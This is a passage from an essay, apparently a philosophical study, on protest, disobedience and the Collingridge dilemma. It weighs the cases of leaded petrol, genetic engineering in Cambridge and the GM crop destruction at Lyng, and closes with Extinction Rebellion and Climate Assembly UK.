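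The Surgeon General had meant the conference to spend two or three days on alternatives, but it ended after less than seven hours without discussing them. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol mixed with 30 per cent alcohol, and had praised the mixture. By April 1925 he and his superior were telling the press that there was no known alternative to lead. Alcohol was expensive, but about two dozen other industrial countries already used it in petrol, and in American government tests in 1933 a 20 per cent blend was almost exactly as good as leaded fuel. Some alternatives were also dangerous. A London bus company had tested a mixture of alcohol and benzene in 1919, and scientists later discovered that benzene causes cancer.

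### Fifty years to change course

By the late 1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained the additive. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop telling customers that the additive was dangerous.

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who ran a laboratory founded by the industry, was the leading authority on the safety of leaded petrol. He found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in Mexican villagers living far from any industry. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and that these amounts were harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had earlier worked out the age of the Earth, showed that Kehoe had confused "normal" with "natural". Patterson's evidence included ancient ice from Greenland, and he and his colleagues estimated that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their ancestors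 had before industry. The Public Health Service did not renew its contract with Patterson, and the American Petroleum Institute ended its own contract with him.

The car industry helped to end the use of lead. In 1970 General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl eight years earlier, announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet new clean air rules. Lead ruins the platinum in these devices. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction of lead in all petrol to protect health. Ethyl and DuPont persuaded a court to set the order aside, but lost on appeal in 1976, when the appeal court held that under the Clean Air Act regulators should act before harm occurs.

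Herbert Needleman then collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children and compared the lead in the teeth with the children's later development. Sutton, in a history of the campaign against leaded petrol, reports that the children with more lead had IQ scores about four points lower on average. The Lead Industries Association responded by asking Congress to abandon or delay legislation.

As refiners in the United States halved the amount of lead they used in petrol between 1976 and 1980, the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and the European Union ended general sales from 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

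### The harm that remained

In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (PNAS, 2022), McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated how much harm childhood lead exposure had done to Americans alive in 2015. They used blood tests that a national health survey had taken from 11,616 young children since 1976. No comparable tests exist for earlier years, so they estimated blood lead back to 1940 from the consumption of leaded petrol, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then multiplied a published estimate of the IQ points a child loses at each level of blood lead by the number of people at that level.

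The total loss came to 824 million IQ points, or an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, at 5.9 points each. Few people would notice a loss of this size in someone they knew, but Needleman and Gee note that if a population's average falls by five points, the number of people with severe intellectual disabilities doubles and the number of exceptionally gifted people halves.

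These figures include lead from paint, pipes and other sources, so they overstate the effect of petrol alone, although McFarland and colleagues regard petrol as the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The figures for children born before the mid-1970s also depend on the assumption that leaded petrol use and blood lead levels were related in the same way in earlier decades. But blood tests do not fully capture a child's exposure over time, so the true loss of IQ may be larger. Even if the true loss were only a quarter of the estimate, the harm would still be large.

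The study projects that the total will fall to 709 million points by 2030, mainly because many of the people affected will have died by then. Reuben said in a Duke University article on the study that lead exposure is not like a torn shoulder that heals.

Governments could therefore reverse the decision to allow leaded petrol, and eventually did, but they could not undo its effects on the people who grew up with it. The decision did not take away future choice, because Americans whom lead had harmed as children could still vote, sue and ban the fuel. So if only the loss of future choice weakens the duty to wait, an opponent of leaded petrol in 1925 had as strong a duty to wait as an opponent of any other harmful product.

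That may seem too strict, since children bore most of the harm and had no vote. An early opponent of leaded petrol had a better argument, though. The duty to wait requires the losing side to keep trying to persuade people, but here the industry paid for nearly all the research, and a federal agency silenced the industry's commercial rivals. The public had also never voted on the matter. Smith's defence of disobedience as a response to unequal social power fits this case better than an argument from irreversible harm.

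### The two sides of the dilemma

Collingridge argued that a technology is hard to control at any stage. Early on, people could control it but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know about the harm, control has become "costly and slow".

The dilemma's information problem arises because many effects of a technology appear only once it is widely used and people have changed their habits around it. For example, a laboratory test of an engine cannot show how 50 years of exhaust will affect a city's children.

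The control side of the dilemma arises from entrenchment, as other things come to depend on a technology. Engineers design engines for leaded fuel, refiners plan their plants around it, and drivers buy cars that they expect to keep for years. Each decision is sensible by itself but adds something that somebody will have to replace if the fuel changes. The companies that profit also gain money to spend on resisting change. The dilemma differs from the pacing problem because faster legislation would not remove it. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would still lack information at the start and find change expensive later.

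Edward Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, says that Collingridge based his account mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a review of his work, add high-rise buildings, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He knew the history of lead well. He supervised McEvoy's (1979) thesis on lead in petrol, and in his work on experts he discussed the "Kehoe problem", in which a few authorities dominate a field and their mistakes go unchallenged.

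Leaded petrol fits the control side of the dilemma better than the information side. In 1925 scientists already knew that lead builds up in the body and that small daily amounts can poison people. They did not know whether the amounts in the street were large enough to do so. That would have been hard to find out in seven months, but the government could have paid for independent research at any time in the next 40 years. Much of the ignorance that protected leaded petrol came from the government's choice not to fund that research, rather than from the newness of the technology.

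Parson thinks the dilemma is real but less severe than in its strongest versions. Regulators have often dealt well with new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, such as a new kind of factory that emits a well-known pollutant. They have more trouble when scientists discover a new way of causing harm, which can happen even with an old substance at doses everyone had thought safe, as it did with lead. Early critics of a technology are in a stronger position on Parson's account than on Collingridge's, provided they can explain how the harm would occur.

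The dilemma also depends on assumptions about time, knowledge and power, which *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) sets out and questions. For example, a technology may have no clear early stage, and perhaps no one ever had the power to steer it.

### Choosing errors that people can correct

Collingridge thought some control was still possible. Following Popper, he believed that people will always make mistakes, so he put little trust in forecasts. He advised preferring technologies whose errors people can detect quickly and correct cheaply. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". When that cost is unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they abandon them.

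Collingridge therefore favoured many small units over a few large ones, and several competing technologies over dependence on one. Nuclear power did badly by these standards because reactors are large, take years to build and need specialised infrastructure. He also wanted people to keep monitoring entrenched technologies. This approach gives up some efficiency, since large, inflexible systems are often cheaper to run as long as nothing goes wrong.

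Leaded petrol does not look especially hard to correct by these standards. The EPA estimated that removing the lead would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while the industry put the figure at a million in a full-page advertisement. Refiners could reduce the lead gradually while drivers replaced their old cars. The main problem was detecting the harm, which was slow and had no obvious symptoms. By the 1960s it was also hard to find anyone without lead in their body for comparison. A technology that is fairly cheap to abandon can still do enormous damage if nobody recognises the mistake for 50 years.

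Genus and Stirling complain that researchers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect these remedies. They also point out that Collingridge wanted decisions to include the people affected, but did not explain how to identify those people or give them influence over powerful companies. They think his preference for small steps fits badly with problems such as climate change, which seem to require large changes quickly.

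Parson counts artificial intelligence among the technologies he calls weakly defined, because one name covers many methods and uses. A rule aimed at "AI" as a whole may restrict harmless products and miss dangerous ones. Collingridge's test is more useful when applied to particular decisions. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it cannot recall the copies. Large data centres have several of the features that worried Collingridge about nuclear power, including high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, so their owners will be reluctant to leave them idle.

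### What waiting is worth

Economists can calculate when it is better to delay a decision. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that a developer might permanently destroy. They showed that if people will learn more later, preserving the area has option value even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

Suppose that a project has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. Building it gains 10 if it is safe and loses 60 if it is not. Waiting costs 2 and reveals which is true, so a builder who waits will go ahead only if the project is safe. The average results are:

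- Build now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3
- Wait, then decide: 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7
- Build now, if later correction could cut the loss to 5: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5

Waiting is better by 4 when the loss is permanent, but building at once is better by 1.5 when people can correct most of the loss, even though the chance of a mistake is the same. These numbers illustrate Collingridge's advice that people can reasonably experiment with technologies whose errors they can correct, but should hold back from others until they know more.

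The calculation assumes that the builder will learn the answer by waiting. If the builder learns nothing, they lose 2 and then face the original gamble, so waiting is worth only 1. With these numbers, waiting is better than building at once only if the chance of learning the answer is more than one in three.

It also assumes that nobody else builds in the meantime. Suppose a rival is certain to go ahead, and an unsafe project would do the same damage to everyone, whoever built it. The builder who waits can still gain 10 if the project is safe but can no longer avoid the loss of 60, so waiting is again worth only 1. Waiting remains the better choice only if the chance that a rival goes ahead is below two in three. This matters a great deal for a protest that delays one company among several. The amount subtracted for waiting must also include what people lose by going without the technology,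 which may be far more than 2.

The information side of Collingridge's dilemma casts doubt on the first assumption, because some knowledge comes only from use. Needleman could find lead in children's teeth only because the children had already absorbed it. We may therefore learn very little from a pause in which nobody does research. Long-term studies in a few towns would have been a better way to learn about leaded petrol, since far fewer people would have been exposed. But a limited trial makes sense only if the harm stays within it, and it may not if the thing being tested might escape human control.

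### Acting early and knowing little

The dilemma gives protesters a good reason to act early, because by the time they have proof, millions of people may depend on the thing they oppose. The reason is stronger if the outcome would prevent people from choosing differently later. Opponents of leaded petrol could still win late, though change was expensive by then, whereas a catastrophe that ended self-government would leave opponents no later chance. Parson makes a similar reservation about environmental regulation. It has usually caught up with pollution eventually, but this counts as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden or irreversible collapse.

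However, protesters who act early know no more than anyone else about whether a particular technology is dangerous. The dilemma doesn't help them find out, because it applies equally to technologies that turn out to be harmless. Henderson's warning is famous because he was right. Before two large particle colliders opened, a few experts thought the experiments might destroy the Earth and so deserved serious assessment, while others thought this impossible. The experiments went ahead and did no harm. Someone who relied only on the dilemma would have had as much reason to blockade a collider as a petrol refinery.

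So early protesters need some evidence, and what they can reasonably demand depends on how much they have. Critics in 1925 could point to dead workers and a known poison. This justified demanding independent research and a halt to sales in the meantime. The government could have lifted the halt if the results were reassuring. The same evidence was weaker support for a permanent ban. Parson draws a similar conclusion for regulators, who may need to impose controls before they understand a risk but should be able to loosen or tighten them later. He admits that this would give technical experts more power and somewhat weaken democratic control.

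Calling for research and a temporary halt suits protest that aims to put an issue on the agenda. Genus and Stirling think later work on "uninvited" collective action may help fill the gap in Collingridge's work about people whom decision-makers ignore. Preventive direct action needs better evidence than agenda-setting protest does, because it takes the decision away from the public.

By the 1970s opponents of leaded petrol had much better evidence but less need to break the law. Senate hearings had exposed the dispute over Kehoe's claims, Congress had passed the Clean Air Act, and the EPA was defending its rules in court. In Britain, a lawful campaign for lead-free petrol began in 1982, and the government accepted its main demand the following year. The case for disobedience had been strongest in the 1920s and 1930s, when independent research had stopped and few people were paying attention.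 But even the best-informed critics could not say then how much harm the lead would do.

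## Genetic engineering: a citizens' board in Cambridge and destroyed crops in Norfolk

Critics of genetic engineering in the 1970s had less evidence than the early opponents of leaded petrol, who could point to dead workers. But they had a new reason to worry, because an altered organism, unlike lead, might multiply, and nobody could recall it if it escaped and spread. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, responded to this fear by halting some experiments and asking a board of residents whether they were safe. In 1999 Greenpeace volunteers in the English county of Norfolk responded by cutting down a trial crop.

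### Scientists pause their own work

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a letter published in July 1974 in which the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Berg and his colleagues worried that a common gut bacterium might become untreatable or carry genes linked to cancer.

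The letter also called for a conference, which was held in 1975 at Asilomar, California. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains that by then most of the scientists were no longer asking whether the work should go ahead, but under what conditions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines based largely on the conference. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well their facilities kept organisms in. They also relied on biological containment, the use of weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. Scientists would manage both kinds of containment, and people living near the laboratories had no role.

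### A moratorium by one vote

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. It announced a renovation in the classified section of a local paper without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and a left-wing group called Science for the People warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow toward a daycare centre. In June 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read a newspaper cover story titled "Biohazards at Harvard". Vellucci enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park.

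The council held two crowded hearings. In the recording transcribed as MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to spell out its abbreviations, because most people in the room "don't understand your alphabet". At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It relied on the city's ordinary public health powers, which it could also use against a source of filth.

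The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The city manager, James Sullivan, appointed nine residents to it, including a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, and a businessman who had once been mayor. He rejected advice to balance supporters and opponents because he expected the two sides to form hostile camps and compete for the neutral members. He also rejected calls for a panel of biologists, because the dispute had started among scientists and he doubted that he could find any without a settled view (Sullivan, 1976).

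Two of the board's members were doctors, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases, and Scheffler describes another member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, as aligned with Science for the People. But none had done biological research, according to the local newspaper Cambridge Day. The newspaper reports that the board met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* counts 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. The scientists had to show beyond reasonable doubt that the work was safe for the city. This put the burden of proof on the researchers, whereas the Ethyl company had successfully put it on its critics in 1925.

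The council extended the moratorium for another three months while the board worked. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. The most important was that every P3 experiment should use bacteria of at least the "EK2" grade, which rarely survive outside a laboratory. The board declined to discuss the philosophical questions that genetic engineering raised, but insisted that scientists should not weigh the risks and benefits among themselves.

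Both sides praised the board's work. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes the biologist George Wald, who still opposed the research, as saying the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, liked the report but thought the EK2 rule strict enough for a P4 laboratory.

On 7 February Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's recommendations. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment, fined violators 200 dollars a day and let the health commissioner close their laboratories. It also required research institutions to test their new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, check laboratory workers' guts for escaped bacteria, and report any unusual illness.

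Nobody broke the law to bring this about. The opponents did not need to, because they had an elected body that could stop the work, scientists inside Harvard who could explain the danger, and only two universities to watch. They were also lucky, because if one more councillor had voted against the moratorium, they would have had to choose between waiting and disobeying while MIT, which already had P3 laboratories, went ahead.

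The moratorium covered only one city. Harvard's new laboratory would not have been ready before May 1977 anyway, and Harvard biologists borrowed space at MIT and in New York. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared that Cambridge's rules would delay him, did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. If the danger had been a worldwide epidemic, a strict local ordinance would have given Cambridge little protection.

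### How the fears look now

The feared accident has not happened. Within a few years scientists had completed more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA without any sign of harm to people or the environment. Almost all specialists in infectious disease agreed that a piece of foreign DNA could not turn the weakened laboratory strain into a dangerous one. In 1982 a technician at the Cambridge company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The spill caused a scare but no outbreak, though the company's president had to take samples from the sewers and answer hostile questions from the city.

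The precautions may deserve some of the credit, since researchers were using weakened strains and Cambridge had banned the experiments the NIH ranked most hazardous. The original debate also overlooked some risks. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the fear was both overblown and underblown, because people thought about accidental release and ignored bioterrorism. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, thinks Meselson, a campaigner against biological weapons who was not at Asilomar, would have helped the participants understand that threat.

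The precautions did little lasting harm to research or business in Cambridge. The MIT virologist David Baltimore complained that the ordinance banned work the NIH allowed, and some research did move away for a while. But by 1980 Biogen preferred Cambridge to its neighbours because the political battle there was over. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried to settle in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up when residents objected and the city considered a ban. Vellucci dropped his opposition once biotechnology companies began paying taxes. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

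So the city could take a precaution that looks excessive in hindsight and later relax it. It revised the ordinance in 1981 to allow large-scale production.

### The maize field at Lyng

In Britain the argument was about genetically modified (GM) crops grown in open fields. Companies had developed varieties that could survive a powerful weedkiller, so a farmer could spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, worried about the insects and birds that lived on those weeds. In 1998 the government agreed to hold farm-scale trials before any commercial planting.

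One trial was a six-acre field of maize at Lyng in Norfolk, owned by the farmer William Brigham and his family. At about five in the morning on 26 July 1999, shortly before the maize was due to flower and shed pollen, 28 Greenpeace volunteers arrived with a motor mower. Lord Melchett, Greenpeace's executive director and himself a Norfolk farmer, led them. They cut about a sixth of the crop and sealed it in bags, intending to deliver it to AgrEvo, the company that owned it, but the police arrested them all first. They did about £750 of damage to the crop.

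The volunteers acted openly, hurt nobody and stood trial, which fits civil disobedience. Because they meant to remove the whole crop, they were also taking preventive direct action.

Prosecutors charged them with theft and criminal damage. In April 2000, after a 12-day trial, a jury in Norwich cleared them of theft but could not agree on criminal damage (The Independent, *Greenpeace activists face new trial over attack on GM crops*). At a retrial that September, the jury took five hours to acquit them.

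The volunteers did not deny cutting the maize. They pleaded "lawful excuse" under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, which allows people to damage property to protect other property. The defendant must honestly believe, even if mistakenly, that the other property needs immediate protection and that the means are reasonable in the circumstances. The volunteers said they were preventing genetic contamination, and the need looked immediate because the maize would soon release pollen. This plea is narrower than the necessity defence, which does not depend on protecting property.

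The plea is easier to use for prevention than for symbolic protest. *Greenpeace Trial* (2000), in the activist newsletter Earth First! Action Update, reports that the aim of removing the entire crop was crucial to the defence. A volunteer who had cut one row for the cameras would have protected nobody's fields and would have found the plea much harder to use. Habermas wanted civil disobedience to remain symbolic, so what helped the Lyng volunteers in court counts against them in his theory.

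The jurors could acquit without deciding whether the maize endangered anyone's crops. They gave no reasons, as is normal for juries, and may have acquitted simply because they thought the defendants sincere. The verdict therefore fell short of the total vindication of the campaign that Melchett claimed in the statement Greenpeace (2000) issued the same day. In Farmers Weekly's *GM acquittal sets no precedent* (2000), an agricultural lawyer pointed out that another jury could decide a similar case differently. Greenpeace did win again with the same plea, however. Ecolex's *The Kingsnorth Six Trial* (2008) reports the acquittal of six activists who had tried to shut down a coal-fired power station.

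### "GM Nation?"

The government's advisers on biotechnology recommended a public debate, and in 2002 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, agreed to pay for one, along with a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits. The organisers called the debate "GM Nation?" and held it over six weeks in the summer of 2003. In an Open University programme, one organiser recalls a struggle to get the budget doubled and the timetable extended. Michael Meacher, who was environment minister until 2003, says in the same programme that the government did not want too many people to join in.

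There were 675 meetings, 20,000 attendees and 36,557 completed feedback forms, according to a press report that the campaign group GMWatch reposted as *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*. More than half of participants said that GM crops should never be introduced under any circumstances, according to a BBC report in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003).

These people had chosen to take part, and many had probably made up their minds already. The organisers tried to correct for this with ten smaller groups that excluded anyone who knew much about the subject or was involved in it. Each group met twice, at the beginning and end of the consultation. Their members were more open-minded but still very cautious, and they seemed to grow more hostile as they learned more. A team evaluating the debate then commissioned an ordinary opinion survey, which found that 36 per cent opposed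 GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

The Lyng volunteers could not claim to have acted for a settled majority, because many members of the public wanted to know more before they decided.

### The trials and the decision

The results of the farm-scale trials came out in October 2003. Times Higher Education's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* (2003) reports that conventional beet and oilseed rape were better for wildlife than the GM versions, but that GM maize did less harm to many groups of wildlife than conventional maize.

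The maize result had a serious weakness because farmers had sprayed the conventional maize with atrazine, a weedkiller that the European Union was about to ban. GM maize had therefore outperformed a method that farmers would soon have to abandon. A parliamentary committee called the comparison invalid and wanted new trials before any planting, as BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004) notes.

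Beckett announced the decision on 9 March 2004, in a statement in Hansard (2004), the official report of parliamentary debates. Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and rape anywhere in the European Union if farmers managed them as in the trials. It would accept the maize in principle, on conditions that included further monitoring of weedkiller use. When an opposition MP asked why the government had held a public debate only to ignore it, Beckett replied that the debate was never meant as a referendum. Another MP complained that Parliament had not voted on a choice that was "probably irreversible".

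The company behind the maize soon withdrew it. In mid-April, Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004) welcomed the news that no GM crop was likely to be grown commercially in Britain for several years.

The crop-cutters probably deserve little credit for this. The government had agreed to the trials the year before the Lyng raid, on the advice of its own wildlife agency. It held the public debate because an advisory committee recommended one, and it rejected the beet and rape because of what the trials found. Beckett did not mention the destruction of crops in her statement, though ministers rarely admit that lawbreakers influenced them. The raid and the two court cases drew a great deal of attention to the subject, which may have made the government more willing to hold a debate and the company less willing to persevere. But many lawful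 campaigners were applying pressure too. Organisations with eight million members between them, including the National Trust and the Women's Institutes, wrote to the prime minister asking for a delay.

### Destroying the evidence

The raid raises a problem for preventive action in general. The Lyng field was part of the trial programme that later gave the government its reasons for opposing two of the three crops. The European Union decided whether to approve the crops, and according to the press report that GMWatch reposted, Britain could resist approval only with new evidence of harm, which the trials might provide. If activists had destroyed every trial in 1999, they would probably have stopped some pollen from spreading, but they would also have destroyed the best lawful means of keeping the crops out.

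Neither the activists nor anyone else could have known this in advance, which is why the trials were worth holding. Destroying a trial prolongs the ignorance that is one half of the Collingridge dilemma.

Destroying a crop trial also intrudes on other citizens in a different way from blocking a road, because it takes away information that voters on either side could have used. This harms undecided voters most. Both of Dworkin's strategies, persuasion and pressure, leave the majority with the evidence it already had. In Lyng the loss was small, because the volunteers cut a sixth of one field and the programme continued, but the objection would be much stronger against a campaign that stopped the programme.

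Cambridge's moratorium also delayed research and some of what people might have learned from it. But it had an end date, voters could remove the council, and the board spent the time questioning experts. When the research resumed, the ordinance required the laboratories to collect evidence about safety.

### Humphrey's argument and the activists' replies

The basic argument about reversibility comes from *Democratic Legitimacy, Public Justification and Environmental Direct Action*, an article by Mathew Humphrey, a political philosopher at the University of Nottingham. Humphrey supposes that the activists accept the policy as legitimate, so they cannot simply answer that the vote was unfair. In his 2007 book on the same subject, he treats the justification of direct action separately from the idea that democracy cannot cope with an environmental crisis.

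His phrase "one-shot" comes from game theory, where it describes a game played only once. An environmentalist who loses a vote on fuel tax can try again at the next election, but cannot do so after losing a vote on draining a unique wetland.

This argument supports the Lyng volunteers only to the extent that the release was a one-shot matter, which is hard to show for maize. Beckett told MPs that maize has no wild relatives in Britain and that stray seeds were very unlikely to survive the winter. Pollen could still have reached a neighbour's maize, but farmers usually buy new maize seed each year, so the contamination would probably have ended with the harvest. Oilseed rape, by contrast, can cross with wild plants in Britain, and its seeds can survive in the soil for years, so Humphrey's argument would support pulling up GM rape more strongly than GM maize. The narrower argument from foreclosure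 of choice applies to neither crop, because citizens would still have been able to decide about farming.

Activists have a good answer to the objection about evidence, because the trial was itself the release. If a government can't take an organism back, it can't release the organism to find out whether releasing it is wise. On this view, the public should have decided before the trials began, as Cambridge did, using evidence from greenhouses and from countries that already grew the crops. This answer is only as strong as the claim that the release was irreversible, so it is weak for maize. Evidence from abroad was also limited, because the effect on wildlife depends on local weeds and farming methods.

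They can also say that the trials studied the wrong question. Greenpeace feared the spread of altered genes, while the trials mainly compared weeds and insects in differently sprayed fields, so completing them would not have settled the dispute about contamination. This is fair, but the information was still useful, because the findings about weeds and insects led the government to oppose two of the crops. A protester worried only about pollen could have demanded that the company remove the flowers, which would have left much of the wildlife study intact.

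Perhaps their best reply is that a destroyed trial can be planted again next year, whereas an escaped organism may be there for good, so someone who wants to keep options open should prefer to lose the data. This argument works for a single raid that delays a trial by a season. It fails if protesters destroy every new trial, because then the public never gets the evidence and the delay becomes a ban that nobody voted for. On the day of the acquittal, Greenpeace called on the government to end all GM farm experiments.

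## Climate protest in Britain: does disruption force deliberation?

The Greenpeace volunteers at Lyng tried to settle the matter themselves in one field. Agenda-setting protest aims for less because it leaves the answer to the public. British climate campaigners broke the law in large numbers from 2018, and one of their demands was a new way of deliberating. Their record helps show whether disruption can start a debate that lawful politics has failed to start.

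### Repairing a failure to deliberate

The American legal scholar Daniel Markovits thinks that breaking the law can sometimes make a democracy work better. In *Democratic Disobedience* (2005), he asks why citizens should regard a law they voted against as partly their own. He thinks it is because they took part in a process in which citizens engaged with one another, and that merely counting preferences could not make the law partly theirs.

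This engagement depends on institutions that resist constant change. Markovits compares them to a person's intentions. Someone who reconsidered every plan each morning would never carry one out, but someone who never reconsiders becomes stubborn and may benefit from an unwelcome shock. Similarly, the institutions that usually help citizens engage with an issue sometimes keep that issue from being raised. Markovits calls this a democratic deficit. He thinks every democracy will have such deficits, and that nobody can design lawful remedies for all of them in advance.

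In a typical deficit, a policy has significant support but no major party adopts it, the mainstream press ignores it, and lawful protest makes no difference. Losing a vote does not show a deficit, and neither does a poll in which most people want a different policy. When there is a deficit, citizens may break the law to get the policy considered, and may even use some coercion to do so, but they may not coerce anyone into adopting it. Their justification ends once the public takes up the question, even if it then reaffirms the old policy.

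Markovits uses the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) as his example. Its leaders rejected civil disobedience in the early 1960s because they thought it undemocratic for a minority to force its view on the government. He thinks this was a mistake, since the debate over nuclear weapons had never reached the general public. In the 1980s, CND supported disobedience. The Labour Party adopted its policy of unilateral disarmament for the 1983 election and lost badly, and American missiles arrived in Britain anyway. Markovits still counts the campaign as a kind of success, because the government now had to defend its policy in public.

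Markovits also uses this argument to answer Dworkin, who doubted that protesters could justify using pressure against a policy they merely thought unwise. Markovits replies that the lack of debate can justify the pressure, so protesters need not show that the policy is unwise. But Dworkin was writing about West Germany, where people were already debating the missiles fiercely, so the reply is more useful where such debate is missing.

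William Smith reaches a similar view from deliberative democracy, the theory that laws owe their legitimacy to public reasoning among citizens. A chapter of Smith (2013) covers disobedience against "deliberative inertia", which occurs when established ways of discussing an issue crowd out other views. According to The New Polis (2026), Smith argues that disobedience can publicise urgent matters of common concern that have been ignored in public debate. As in Markovits's theory, disobedience can only start the discussion, and other people have to finish it.

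Both theories also apply to reversible harm, because even a debate about parking charges can get stuck. But a stuck debate is more serious when the harm is irreversible, because debate is much less useful if it starts after the damage is permanent.

### Extinction Rebellion's demand for an assembly

Extinction Rebellion launched in Britain in October 2018 with three demands. It wanted the government to tell the truth by declaring a climate and ecological emergency, and to bring the country to net zero by 2025, so that Britain would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emitted. It also wanted the government to create a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot, and let the assembly guide its decisions.

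In April 2019 the movement's supporters blocked five road junctions in central London for about ten days. Police made more than 1,000 arrests, according to *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024).

The demand for an assembly fits Markovits's theory well, because nobody could know in advance what its members would recommend, but the demand for net zero by 2025 doesn't, since it specifies the answer. Extinction Rebellion also declared the social contract "null and void", which goes well beyond asking for a debate.

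It is hard to say whether Britain had a democratic deficit on climate change in 2019. Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously in 2008, and every large party said it wanted to cut emissions, but politicians had said much less about how fast to cut them, who should pay, or whether people should fly less. The deficit therefore looks larger the more narrowly the question is described, which lets critics and campaigners each choose the description that supports their view. Markovits also thinks the case for disobedience is weaker in Britain than in the United States, because British institutions make it easier to change the law.

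On 1 May, less than a week after the blockades ended, the House of Commons approved a Labour motion declaring an "environment and climate emergency". The motion passed without a vote and had no legal force. In June the government made net zero by 2050 a legal target, and six parliamentary committees announced a citizens' assembly on how to reach it.

Much of this had begun earlier, however. In October 2018, about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's launch, the government had asked its climate advisers to look at a net zero target. Two parliamentary committees had held a citizens' assembly on social care that year. Children were also striking from school over the climate, and David Attenborough had just presented a widely watched documentary on it. Of these events, the emergency motion probably owes the most to the blockades, since it came soon afterwards and met part of the first demand,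 but unlike the others it did not commit the government to anything.

### Climate Assembly UK

The organisers of Climate Assembly UK invited 30,000 households. They picked most of these at random but chose a fifth from the poorest areas, where fewer people usually reply. About 1,700 people volunteered, and a computer selected 110 of them to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home, and level of worry about climate change. Matching people's level of worry avoided a problem with the "GM Nation?" debate, where the people who came had often already made up their minds.

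The assembly met over six weekends between January and May 2020, with the later sessions held online because of the pandemic. Members questioned experts, discussed the options in small groups and voted in secret. Their report, published that September, contained more than 50 recommendations. They wanted to end sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars, and of new gas boilers, by 2030–2035. They favoured taxes on air travel that rise with how far and how often someone flies. They also wanted people to eat 20 to 40 per cent less meat and dairy, but voluntarily.

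In several areas these proposals went further than government policy, but they fell far short of net zero by 2025. Extinction Rebellion complained that its 2025 target was not among the options, because the committees had asked how to reach net zero by 2050. The committees could answer that Parliament had just set the 2050 date, but this meant that the committees, not the members, chose which part of the question to reopen.

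The government had not commissioned the assembly and had no duty to follow it. In November 2020 it announced that sales of new petrol and diesel cars would end in 2030, as the assembly wanted, but it had already been consulting on bringing the date forward. It did not adopt the tax on frequent flyers. In September 2023 a new prime minister, Rishi Sunak, moved the date for cars back to 2035 and ruled out new taxes to discourage flying. In 2025 a Labour government restored the 2030 date for cars without a hybrid engine.

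The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had much more influence than Climate Assembly UK, though both only gave advice. The city council created the board, stopped the riskiest experiments while it worked, and voted on its report within weeks. British ministers did none of these things for the assembly, and emissions continued while it met.

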